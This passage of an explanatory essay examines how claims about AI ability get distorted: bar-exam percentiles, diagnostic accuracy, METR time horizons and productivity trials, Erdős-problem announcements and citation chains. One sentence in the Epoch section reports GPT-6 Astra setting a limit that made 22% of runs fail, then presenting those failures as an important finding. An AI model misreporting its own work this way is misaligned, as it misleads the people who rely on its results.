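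Masley and Hao still disagree about whether the calculation should use the most water that Google could draw. Masley estimates that the data centre would use about a fifth of that maximum, as Google's data centres in The Dalles, Oregon, did with a similar permit, and so puts the original error at 4,500-fold. Hao kept the maximum because researchers haven't agreed how much to reduce it, and because companies can ask for more water later, as Amazon did in Spain. The phrase "could use" is accurate, but the comparison is between a data centre's maximum and what residents actually used. The original figure was certainly wrong by a factor of a thousand, but whether the error was larger depends on whether the data centre in Chile would use a similar share of its permit to those in Oregon.

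Hao also corrected the book's claim that AI worldwide could "consume" 1.1 to 1.7 trillion gallons of water a year by 2027, changing "consume" to "use". Li and colleagues had projected that this much water would be withdrawn from rivers and other sources. Power stations return most of the water, and the researchers expected only about a tenth of it to evaporate. In the same month as Hao's correction, *Expert Assessment* (2025) made a similar mistake by comparing AI's projected withdrawals with Denmark's "yearly consumption".

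Masley also makes an error in criticising this passage, giving 150 to 280 billion litres as the study's projection for water consumed in AI data centres worldwide. That range is a forecast for all US data centres in 2028. The study's own figure for AI is 90 to 140 billion litres in 2027, which would have strengthened Masley's argument.

A small share of national water use can still be a large share of one town's supply. Masley cites Google's data centres in The Dalles as an example of a company using far less water than its permit allows. According to Verma and Tan, those data centres took nearly a quarter of all the water available in the town.

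## What lies behind headlines that AI beats humans at a test?

Claims that AI has beaten humans at a test depend on which people took the test and under what conditions. Researchers score AI systems on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions or tasks, and compare the result with a human baseline, which is the score of a particular group of people. Those people may be experts or people paid a few cents per question, and headlines rarely specify which.

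Some claims use a percentile, which is the percentage of a comparison group that scored lower. Someone who runs 10 kilometres in 50 minutes might be at the 80th percentile in a charity run but at the 5th percentile in a club championship. In the best-known cases since 2018, the AI's score was mostly accurate, but the comparison with people was weak.

### Reading and translation in 2018

In January 2018 Microsoft and the Chinese company Alibaba announced that their systems had passed the human score on SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset. Newsweek's headline was that robots could now read better than humans, putting millions of jobs at risk.

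The test covers only a small part of reading. Each question comes with a paragraph from Wikipedia, and the system has to mark the words that answer it. Given the sentence "The bridge opened in 1932 after eight years of work" and the question "When did the bridge open?", it should mark "1932". In the version used at the time, the paragraph always contained the answer, so a system never had to detect when a question couldn't be answered from the paragraph.

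The humans were crowdworkers whom Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues hired online when they built the dataset in 2016. Several workers answered each test question, and the researchers checked how well one worker's answer matched the others'. On the stricter of two measures, a worker who marked "in 1932" when the others marked "1932" got no credit. On that measure, people scored 82.30%, Alibaba's system 82.44% and Microsoft's 82.65%. On the other measure, which gives credit for partial overlap, people were still ahead, with 91% against less than 89% for both systems. The systems had become very slightly better than a crowdworker at marking exactly the words that other crowdworkers would mark.

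Earlier systems were also easy to mislead. In 2017 Jia and Liang added a distracting sentence to each paragraph, and the average score of 16 systems fell from 75% to 36%. But such weaknesses did not last. When the Stanford group added more than 50,000 unanswerable questions to its test in mid-2018, systems fell well behind people again, then caught up within a year.

In March 2018 Microsoft researchers claimed "human parity" in translating Chinese news into English, meaning that evaluators who scored single sentences had found no significant difference between the system's translations and a person's. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk then asked professional translators to compare the two. The translators showed no clear preference on accuracy when they saw isolated sentences, but preferred the human translation when they saw whole articles. A system might, for example, translate a company's name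 one way in the first sentence and another way in the third. Each sentence looks fine alone, but a reader of the article would think there were two companies.

Toral and colleagues also found that part of the Chinese test text had been translated from English, which made it easier to translate back. Microsoft's claim was defensible for single sentences from that test, but the short version, that machines translate as well as people, left out those conditions.

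### GPT-4 and the "top 10%" on the bar exam

The Uniform Bar Exam is a two-day test that many US states give to people who want to practise law. Half of its 400 points come from 200 multiple-choice questions and half from six essays and two longer writing tasks. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it reported in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that the model had scored 298 on a simulated exam, "in the top 10% of test takers". The older GPT-3.5 had scored 213, at about the 10th percentile.

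OpenAI gave no source for the bar exam percentile. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, checked the references OpenAI listed for its exam percentiles and found nothing on the bar exam. The organisation that writes the exam does not publish percentiles. The most likely basis is a footnote in an early draft by the researchers who ran the simulated exam. They wrote that GPT-4's score was "approaching the 90th percentile" on a chart available online. Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023) identified the comparison group as people who took the Illinois bar exam in February 2019.

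The claim soon lost its details, though ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile* kept the word "nearing". Illinois Tech, the university of one of the researchers, announced in *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* that GPT-4 had "scored a 75 percent on the bar exam", good enough for the 90th percentile. The 75% was the share of multiple-choice questions it got right, while the percentile was for the whole exam. Bucerius Law School's *OpenAI and Bucerius Center collaborate on GPT-4 evaluation paper* has nearly the same sentence, with "top 15%" instead of the 90th percentile. Forbes wrote that GPT-4 beat 90% of "lawyers" trying to pass the bar, although most people who take the exam are not lawyers yet.

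### Why February candidates were the wrong comparison

Most law graduates take the bar exam in July, and many of those who fail try again in February. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates were repeating the exam. Repeaters score much lower on average, so the same score falls at a higher percentile in February. On the Illinois charts that Martínez used, a score of 300 is at the 90th percentile in February and the 70th in July.

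Martínez, then a doctoral student at MIT, also estimated how GPT-4 compared with people taking the exam for the first time and with those who passed it.

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays and writing tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Those who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

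The July figures come from a published chart, but the last two rows depend on assumptions. Martínez assumed that first-timers' scores follow a bell curve. He took the average from official data and worked out the spread from the pass rate in New York. On that curve, 62% of first-timers score below GPT-4 and 31% score below 270, the most common pass mark. Leaving out everyone who failed gives GPT-4's rank among those who passed:

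$$\frac{0.62 - 0.31}{1 - 0.31} \approx 0.45$$

The paper's abstract gives this result as the 48th percentile, but its tables and results section give the 45th. The mix-up may have come from one of the tables, where the 48th percentile corresponds to a score of 300, slightly above GPT-4's 298.

The 15th percentile for essays is probably a little too low. To get it, Martínez left out everyone with an essay score below 135, half the pass mark. But candidates can pass with essay scores that low if they do well enough on the multiple-choice questions, and GPT-4's essays outscored theirs too. Assuming a correlation of 0.7 between the two halves of the exam, GPT-4's essays would be at about the 20th percentile among people who passed, which is still far below average.

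GPT-4's essay score is itself uncertain. In *GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (2024), the final version of the original study, Katz, Bommarito and colleagues say that two of them, a law professor and a practising attorney, graded the essays together. The two compared the answers with sample "good" answers released by state bars and asked colleagues to check a selection. Martínez objects that the graders used no official marking guide, reported no training as bar exam graders, and at first knew which answers were GPT-4's. Katz and colleagues also gave GPT-4 each part of an essay question separately, after finding that this produced more detailed answers. If the essay score of 140 were nine points too high, GPT-4's essays would fall from the 48th to the 31st percentile among July candidates.

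The multiple-choice score is much more reliable. When Martínez repeated that test, GPT-4 got 75.6% of the questions right, compared with 75.7% originally. But the instructions made a large difference. GPT-4 got 70.9% when he simply asked it to answer each question, and 79.5% when he added sample questions with worked answers. Those scores would place it at the 70th and 95th percentiles of July candidates.

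### The original researchers' defence

Katz and Bommarito told Reuters in May 2023 that they stood by the 90th-percentile figure. They called it conservative because they had excluded GPT-4's high essay scores and compared the model with candidates from before the Covid-19 pandemic, which may have harmed students' learning.

Neither argument resolves the objection about February. Discarding high essay scores affects GPT-4's score, but Martínez accepted that score when he calculated the 68th percentile. The pandemic can't explain the gap either, because his July chart, from 2018, also predates it.

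They also promised to correct "points of confusion and misunderstanding" in the final paper. Its main text gives the score, now 297, and the pass marks that GPT-4 exceeded, but not the 90th percentile. Its conclusion that GPT-4 passed the exam is well supported, since the score was 27 points above the usual pass mark. OpenAI had also checked GPT-4's training data for the questions and found none.

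Even a correct percentile would be weak evidence of legal skill, because candidates gain almost nothing from scoring far above the pass mark. Alexander (2024) reports in *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive* that Martínez compared them to recruits who must run a mile in seven minutes and have no reason to train to run it in six. The exam also leaves out most of what lawyers do for clients.

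Some later researchers cite the claim and the criticism together. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025), a study that trained smaller models on bar exam questions, gives the 90th percentile followed by Martínez's 68th and 45th. All these figures describe a model from early 2023, so they don't show how today's far more capable models would do on the essays or anything else.

### Microsoft's "four times as accurate as doctors"

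In June 2025 Microsoft announced that its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, had correctly diagnosed 85.5% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while experienced doctors averaged 20%. The claim that the system was more than four times as accurate as doctors comes from this comparison. The system worked through each case in steps, asking questions and ordering tests before giving a diagnosis.

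The human baseline was 21 generalist doctors from the United States and Britain. Microsoft disclosed that it had them work without colleagues, textbooks, search engines or AI. In practice, a family doctor who couldn't explain a patient's symptoms would look things up and refer the patient to a specialist. The doctors also worked on only 56 of the cases, so the AI's 85.5% and the doctors' 20% were measured on different sets of cases.

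The journal publishes these cases because they are unusual, and none of the patients was healthy. The test therefore can't show how often the system would wrongly diagnose a rare disease in someone with a cold. A doctor who is right about 95 of 100 ordinary patients could still misdiagnose nearly all of the journal's cases.

Much of the system's accuracy also comes from the model inside it. OpenAI's o3 alone got 78.6% right, almost four times the doctors' score. The cheaper version of MAI-DxO got about 80% right, and its main advantage over o3 was that the tests it ordered cost about 70% less. The study is good evidence that AI could help doctors with rare diseases, but it does not show that a patient in a clinic would see a fourfold difference.

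### What a "time horizon" measures

In March 2025, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, introduced a different way to compare AI with people. It timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then tested which ones AI agents could complete. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

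METR fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. It can be written as

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^k}$$

where *P* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the time horizon and *k* is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model in early 2025, *h* was just under an hour and *k* was about 1. A hypothetical model with the same *k* and a horizon of eight hours would have these chances.

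| Time a skilled person needs | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 89% |
| 2 hours | 80% |
| 8 hours | 50% |
| 16 hours | 33% |
| 32 hours | 20% |

The eight hours in an eight-hour horizon are how long the task takes a person. People often read them as how long the AI can work alone, but it may finish the same task in twenty minutes. Another common misreading is that the AI can do anything a person does in a working day. This hypothetical model fails half of the eight-hour tasks and a fifth of the two-hour ones, and the tasks are more self-contained and easier to grade than most office work.

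The people in the baseline were also usually new to the code they worked on. In a small comparison, METR found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as the people who maintained the software. A task rated at eight hours might therefore take an experienced employee less than two hours.

The estimates also become very uncertain once a model can do nearly all of the tasks. In February 2026 METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours, with a range from 6 to 98 hours, and warned that its test was almost too easy to measure the model. Newer models often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

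### Late 2026: top scores and unfinished work

The best current models can write and test software, operate a computer, analyse scientific data and carry out long research tasks with little help. They have also solved mathematical problems open for decades, including some posed by Paul Erdős. On many benchmarks they have reached or passed the human baseline. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. It also scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how well a system explores and solves unfamiliar environments. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs that test, said Astra beat the foundation's human baseline for efficiency on 96% of the levels.

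Wharton professor Ethan Mollick thinks Anthropic's newest model is "almost" an artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) defines AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. "Jagged" refers to the remaining gaps, which he no longer attributes to simple errors.

Tests based on paid work show larger gaps. The Remote Labor Index contains 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Evaluators compare the AI's work with a paid professional's and count the project as automated if the AI's is at least as good. When the test came out, the best agent automated 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* puts Claude Fable 5 at 15.8%, while The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1%.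 The first number looks right, because 15.8% of 240 is 38 projects and no whole number of projects gives 16.1%. Either way, the share rose about sixfold in eight months, and Anthropic has since released a stronger model.

Headlines can also make AI look worse than a test shows. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that Fable 5 fully solved only 3% of the 91 tasks in AA-Briefcase, which are drawn from projects lasting several weeks. "Fully" means meeting every criterion on the marking list. A worker with an independent 90% chance of meeting each of 20 criteria would meet all 20 only about 12% of the time. A model could therefore score 3% while doing mostly good work, and without a human score on the same tasks, the result can't show that people do better.

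Epoch AI avoided part of this problem by testing models on its own work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how the group graded AI output by the standards it applies to its employees. According to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, October 2026), the test covered six models and 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the criteria on average.

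Hong and colleagues stress that the 65% figure doesn't mean AI could do 65% of the job, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of those pieces of work. The models did better on clearly defined work such as coding than on work that needed judgement. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then reported those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

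However, the test is biased against AI. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If testers remove the tasks AI can do, the rest will always make it look as if AI can't do the job.

Epoch also combines many benchmarks into a single index of capabilities, but models with similar totals can have different strengths. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and Fable 5.1 scored 164, but Fable led on software by 167 to 164. The benchmarks vary in quality. Mantell and Stewart report that, of eight Epoch reviewed in October, it verified one, found three flawed and lacked enough information to judge the other four.

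A top score on Epoch's index doesn't mean that a model can do Epoch's work. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported results for those two models and four others on Epoch's own tasks. None of the six, which included the two highest scorers on the index, met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees.

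## What happens when AI improves after a claim has been checked?

Epoch AI dated its November results and named the models, so readers in 2027 will know that they describe older systems. People often drop those details when they repeat findings about what AI can't do. "GPT-5 didn't solve those problems" may be accurate when a critic writes it, but people can repeat it for a year as if it described AI in general. Two sound findings from 2025, one about mathematics and one about programming, became misleading in roughly this way.

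### How ten old solutions became new ones

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed thousands of problems and offered cash prizes for many of them. In 2023 the English mathematician Thomas Bloom began listing them on a website, marking each as open or solved. "Open" meant only that Bloom didn't know of a paper that solved the problem.

In October 2025 a claim about these problems grew over three posts on X, which eWeek's *Math-etic! GPT-5’s Math ‘Breakthrough’ Gets F-Minus for Hype* (2025) quotes:

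- Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that GPT-5 Pro had "solved" problem 339 "by realizing it had been solved 20 years ago". The quotation marks around "solved" were his.
- The mathematician Mark Sellke followed up with ten problems that were "listed as open", plus partial progress on eleven others.
- Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", all of them "open for decades".

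The first two posts were accurate, since Bloom's website did list the ten problems as open. Weil instead called them "previously unsolved", which meant that nobody had solved them. "Found" can mean either "worked out" or "looked up", but nobody can look up the solution to an unsolved problem, so in Weil's post it could only mean "worked out". According to The Decoder, Bubeck also wrote of "found solutions", although he knew what the model had contributed.

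Bloom called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation" and explained that GPT-5 had found papers he personally hadn't known about. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode "embarrassing". The OpenAI researchers deleted most of the posts and admitted the mistake. The Decoder then misquoted Bloom's correction as saying "misinterpretation", which moves the blame from the writer to the readers.

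### What the correction did and didn't establish

Bloom had established that GPT-5 produced no new proofs of these ten problems, and that a problem listed as "open" on the website might already have been solved. Some commentators concluded much more. Nusca (2025), in *Did OpenAI’s latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*, judged GPT-5 a better search engine but not the next Carl Friedrich Gauss. A reader commenting on *Erdosgate*, a post by the AI critic Gary Marcus, joked that artificial general intelligence was really "Advanced General Search". The Bloomberg columnist Olson (2025), in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, took the blunder as a sign that OpenAI's path to super-intelligent machines was "looking ever fuzzier". Olson also wrote that the model had passed off other people's answers as its own, but Bubeck's first post had credited the earlier solution,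 and it was Weil who presented the answers as new.

The episode was poor evidence for any of this because the researchers had used GPT-5 to search the literature. Looking up a published proof doesn't test whether a model could have worked one out itself.

The search was also harder than the jokes implied. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) explains that problem 339 comes from a 100-page paper that lists many other problems and has about 700 citations. The website's problem numbers don't help, because Bloom's numbering is far more recent than the papers. A mathematician would normally follow long chains of references or guess the right search phrase, but GPT-5 could start from the problem statement. Bloom himself called its searching "useful and impressive enough" without exaggeration.

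There was already some evidence that GPT-5 could do more than search. In *The QMA Singularity* (September 2025), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described how GPT-5 had suggested a key function for a proof within half an hour. He acknowledged that the model might have seen something similar in its training data, but said he would have called the idea clever if a student had proposed it. Similar attempts with older models a year earlier had gone much less well.

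### New solutions in 2026

The next celebrated attempt repeated October's mistake. On Christmas morning Kevin Barreto, now a Cambridge undergraduate, announced that he and his friend Liam Price had used AI to solve problem 333. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that a few hours later another user of Bloom's website pointed out that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper. By 4 January 2026, less than three months after Weil's post, the pair had used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve problem 728, and this time nobody could find an earlier proof.

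Later that month, a team led by Google DeepMind reported on 700 conjectures that the website listed as open. The team used the company's Gemini model to solve four problems and find forgotten solutions to nine more. Bloom's warning about the word "open" still applied, but the idea that AI could only look up existing solutions was already out of date.

Problem 1196 was a more important success. It concerns primitive sets, which are collections of whole numbers in which no number divides another, such as {2, 5, 9, 21}. Mathematicians had worked on it for 60 years. Price, who had dropped out of college, gave GPT-5.4 Pro only the problem statement, according to Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026). The model did not use the probability-based approach that people had used, and its proof was less than a page long. Price couldn't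 check it himself. He and Barreto later wrote a paper on the result with Terence Tao, Jared Lichtman and other mathematicians.

On 20 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, which Erdős made in 1946. The problem asks how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Nine points in a row give eight such pairs, and a three-by-three grid gives twelve, as Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* illustrates. Erdős knew how to make the number of pairs grow slightly faster than *n*, and conjectured that nobody could do much better. In his version the exponent of *n* gets ever closer to 1 as points are added. The model proved that, for infinitely many values of *n*, some arrangement has at least

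$$n^{1+\delta}$$

pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. The gain is tiny at first, since a million to the power 0.014 is only about 1.2, but the conjecture had ruled out a gain by any fixed power of *n*, however small.

This time OpenAI published the proof with a companion paper by outside mathematicians. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Claims General-Purpose AI Solved an 80-Year Mathematical Problem* linked the outside validation to the company's earlier missteps. Bloom, one of the companion paper's contributors, gave "a moderated yes" to the question of whether the proof had taught mathematicians something new about the problem. A TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Claims It Solved an 80-Year-Old Math Problem* still reminded readers of Weil's post. That was a fair point about the company's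 record, but it was not relevant to a proof that experts had checked.

AI has since produced much stronger results in mathematics. On 1 August, OpenAI announced ten more results, including solutions to three Erdős problems. In September, Smithsonian Magazine covered a dispute over who deserved credit for an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem, which carries a million-dollar prize. Noga Alon of Princeton, who has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, told Quanta Magazine that he had stopped trying because "there is no point anymore".

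### The developers who took 19% longer

The second case began with an experiment by METR, the nonprofit that measures AI time horizons. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes how METR recruited 16 experienced programmers who maintained large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and improve. They had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and for nearly all of them a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models available between February and June 2025.

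The developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. They had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had done so by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning were further off, predicting reductions of 39% and 38% respectively.

The size of the famous slowdown is uncertain, with METR's confidence interval running from 2% to 39%. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the tasks with AI were slightly harder, and the researchers adjusted for that. They found evidence for five causes, including how well the developers knew their code, how large the projects were and how unreliable the AI was. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Becker and colleagues warned that the results did not rule out AI being useful in other settings, or later models speeding up the same developers.

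METR had worried about how people would generalise the result. Its researchers explained in August that they thought "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" was a much safer conclusion than "AI slows down developers" (METR, 2025). They considered basing the main chart's title on the safer conclusion, but decided that this would play down a real result. They put the slowdown in the title instead and included as much context as they could.

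Much of that context soon disappeared, although Marcus's *AI coding may not be helping as much as you think* quoted METR's caveat that the study was "a snapshot in time". The newsletter rkto set the 19% against the $725 billion that the largest cloud companies planned to invest, although that figure of 19% came from only 16 people. On 24 July 2026, Sina published *AI写代码导致开发者效率下降19%* (2026), a headline that means "Writing code with AI makes developers 19% less efficient" and gives no date or model. The headline also misstated the result, because someone who takes 19% longer gets about 16% less done per hour (1/1.19 ≈ 0.84).

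### Why METR couldn't repeat the trial

METR began a second trial in August 2025, in which 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) reported the results the following February in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*.

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
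| Returning developers, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero, but METR was more worried about which developers took part and which tasks they submitted. Many developers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI, so some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One admitted to avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made both problems worse.

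In an invented example, a developer has ten tasks. Five take two hours with or without AI, and the other five take two hours with AI and 20 without. AI cuts the total from 110 hours to 20, but if the developer keeps the second five out of the trial, the researchers will find that AI makes no difference.

METR (2026) therefore thinks its figures probably understate the benefit, and calls them "only very weak evidence" of its size. Some people still reported the result as a clean reversal. *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) corrects posts that claimed an 18% productivity boost without mentioning the selection problem or the weaker result for the 47 new developers.

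Other evidence from 2026 suggests that AI now helps, though less than users think. In a METR survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, while median estimates of the gain in the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR (2026) doubts the size of these gains, partly because developers in its first trial overestimated AI's help by about 40 percentage points. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), which used records from 718 firms rather than self-reports, found that AI raised coding productivity but that firms' software output rose by less, partly because colleagues had to spend longer reviewing the code that AI agents helped to produce.

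### Bowman's case against "underclaiming"

In *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021), Samuel Bowman, then at New York University, argued that researchers who wanted to resist hype were making AI language systems look weaker than they were, for example by citing old failures as if they were current. In 2020, papers were still using Jia and Liang's 2017 test with distracting sentences as evidence about "current deep learning systems", although newer models had halved the error rate on that test by 2019.

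Bowman also criticised new papers for testing old models. He took a random sample of ten papers from a 2021 conference that analysed language models. None covered a model released after summer 2019, and five covered only BERT, a Google model from 2018. On one test of common sense, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while a newer model with a very similar design scored 96%. Bowman had a further objection to tests built only from questions that a particular model gets wrong, because any model that makes mistakes would score zero on a test built from its own errors.

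Bowman accepted that hype was a real problem, and that scepticism was rational when impressive scores so often led to disappointment. But he thought researchers would lose credibility if they exaggerated failures. A company that can see its system working has little reason to listen to critics who say it can't work, even when they are right that it does harm. He proposed that anyone who reports a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it was much weaker than the best available, and whether the test was designed to trick it.

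METR's trial meets all three parts of this rule. In *METR's AI productivity study is really good*, Goedecke praised it for using the latest models when many studies didn't. Bowman's complaint about outdated models therefore doesn't apply to the trial, though it does apply to people who cited the trial in mid-2026 as a finding about AI in general. His rule should also require a date, because "the best available" is only true on the day of writing.

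Bowman also expected that, with each new generation of models, researchers would repeat studies that had found successes but not those that had found failures. METR did try to repeat its study, but the attempt went wrong, partly because developers had come to depend on AI tools.

Bowman's argument fits the Erdős case less well. Nobody had asked GPT-5 to prove anything, so Bloom reported no failure and Bowman's three questions had no test to apply to. Bloom praised what GPT-5 had done, and he was right to correct the earlier overstatement. Only other people underclaimed, in the conclusions they drew from his correction.

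### What to state with a claim about ability

A claim about what AI can or can't do has to name the model, the date, the task and the conditions to stay usable, including who used the model and with what tools and instructions. Barreto and Price found that GPT-5.2 made little progress when they told it a problem was unsolved, so they led it to believe the problems were easier. Someone who had tried only the honest instructions could have accurately reported that the model failed.

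| Short version | Version that will still be accurate later |
|---|---|
| AI can't solve Erdős problems, it only looks them up. | In October 2025 OpenAI researchers used GPT-5 to search the literature, and it found published solutions to ten problems that Bloom's website listed as open. |
| AI makes programmers 19% slower. | From February to June 2025, 16 experienced developers took 19% longer on tasks in large projects they knew well when they could use AI, mainly Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. |
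| AI can now solve Erdős problems. | In May 2026 Google DeepMind reported that its most capable agent had solved 9 of 353 open problems written in formal logic, for a few hundred dollars each. |

Claims of success need these details too. DeepMind's 9 solutions came from 353 problems, a success rate of 2.5%, and those were only the problems that someone had already translated into formal logic. But a success lasts longer as evidence, because Problem 728 will stay solved however much models improve. A claim that no model can solve a particular problem needs checking again with each new release.

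## Why do the numbers change as they are repeated?

An OpenAI vice-president changed the claim about the Erdős problems, while articles by people with no link to METR's study repeated its 19% figure without the date. Self-interest or careless journalism alone would explain only some of the cases so far. Researchers have tested several explanations for how findings change when they are retold, but mostly with health and medical research. Only a few of their studies concern computing or AI, so applying the rest to AI statistics relies partly on analogy.

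### Exaggeration that starts before the news

*The association between exaggeration in health related science news* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) is the best-known test of who exaggerates. It compared 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011 with the underlying papers and with 668 news stories. It looked for advice that went beyond the paper, claims about people based on animals or cells, and causal claims based on correlations. For example, a paper might say that drinking wine "is associated with" cancer, while the press release says that wine increases the risk.

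| Type of exaggeration | Press releases with it | News stories with it, if the release had it | News stories with it, if the release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Causal claims | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Claims about people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

For causal claims, 92 of the news stories followed an exaggerated press release and 169 followed a restrained one. Based on the table's percentages, about 75 of the first group and 30 of the second were exaggerated, so roughly 70% of the exaggerated stories followed an exaggerated release. Scientists usually approve these releases, and Sumner and colleagues hold them mostly responsible.

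The study is observational, so a striking paper may have led the press office and the journalist to exaggerate independently. It also found little sign that exaggeration increases coverage. Newspapers covered 57% of the releases with exaggerated causal claims and 50% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. But the data are also compatible with an increase of up to 22 percentage points, so press officers who think exaggeration helps could still be right. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) found that overstated causal claims in press releases became less common after the study, although the timing alone doesn't show that the study was the reason.

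There is less evidence from computing. For *Disseminating Research News in HCI*, Smith, Nevarez and Zhu (2020) interviewed 12 researchers who study how people use computers, and all 12 recalled at least one case of misleading coverage. One had issued a press release listing several findings, including a minor one that children want their parents to ask before posting about them. A blog turned that into "Kids Wish Parents Would Shut the Hell Up on Social Media". The study interviewed only researchers, who may remember journalists' mistakes better than their own.

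For *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings*, Wührl, Wright and colleagues (2024) paid people with relevant degrees to compare findings from papers with news stories or tweets about them. In computer science, the news story or tweet sounded more certain than the paper in 43.5% of pairs, the highest share of the four fields they studied. It was more general than the paper in 42.9% and less general in 30.4%.

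Retelling also made many findings sound weaker. Across all four fields, certainty changed in 60% of pairs and rose in about 33%, so it must have fallen in about 27%. These rates are probably too high, because the researchers removed pairs in which the retelling was almost identical to the paper. The judges also often disagreed. Their agreement on certainty in computer science was 0.15, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

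### How citation builds authority

A claim can gain support in the literature without gaining any evidence. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, the neurologist Steven Greenberg (2009) traced one such claim through 242 medical papers and 675 citations. The claim was that a protein known from Alzheimer's disease also builds up in and damages the muscles of people with a particular muscle disease.

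Ten of the papers contained the data most relevant to the question. Four, all from one laboratory, supported the belief, and six weakened or contradicted it. The four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to these data. Nobody had refuted the other six, but later authors ignored them. Even the laboratory behind the four supportive papers ignored them, although it had produced two of the six.

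Some guesses were restated as facts when they were cited. One paper suggested that deposits of the protein "may represent early changes" in the disease, and a later paper cited it for the claim that the deposits do come first. Of 37 citations in support of this timing, nine led to papers that didn't mention it. Greenberg calls these dead ends. Davidson's footnote for the 65% figure is also a dead end, because the government report it cited doesn't contain the number.

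Review articles made the support look broader than it was. Greenberg counted chains of citations between papers and found that 95% ran through four reviews by one research group. That percentage makes the reviews seem more dominant than they were, because a few citations can create many chains. If 20 papers cite one review and the review cites four experiments, those 24 citations create 80 chains from a paper to an experiment. Still, a reader who found 20 papers in agreement might not realise that all of them depended on one review.

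Greenberg chose a single claim, partly because so many people accepted it, and studied how people cited it rather than whether it was true. *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* applies a similar method to two headline figures, one about food and one about water. Its citation networks contain 764 and 2,926 documents. The researchers traced the citations back and counted how many paths ended in a document that gave no source or didn't make the claim.

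AI statistics can gain false support in the same way. For example, the estimates that 47%, 9% and 14% of jobs are at high risk all rest on the same 70 labels.

### Why qualifiers disappear first

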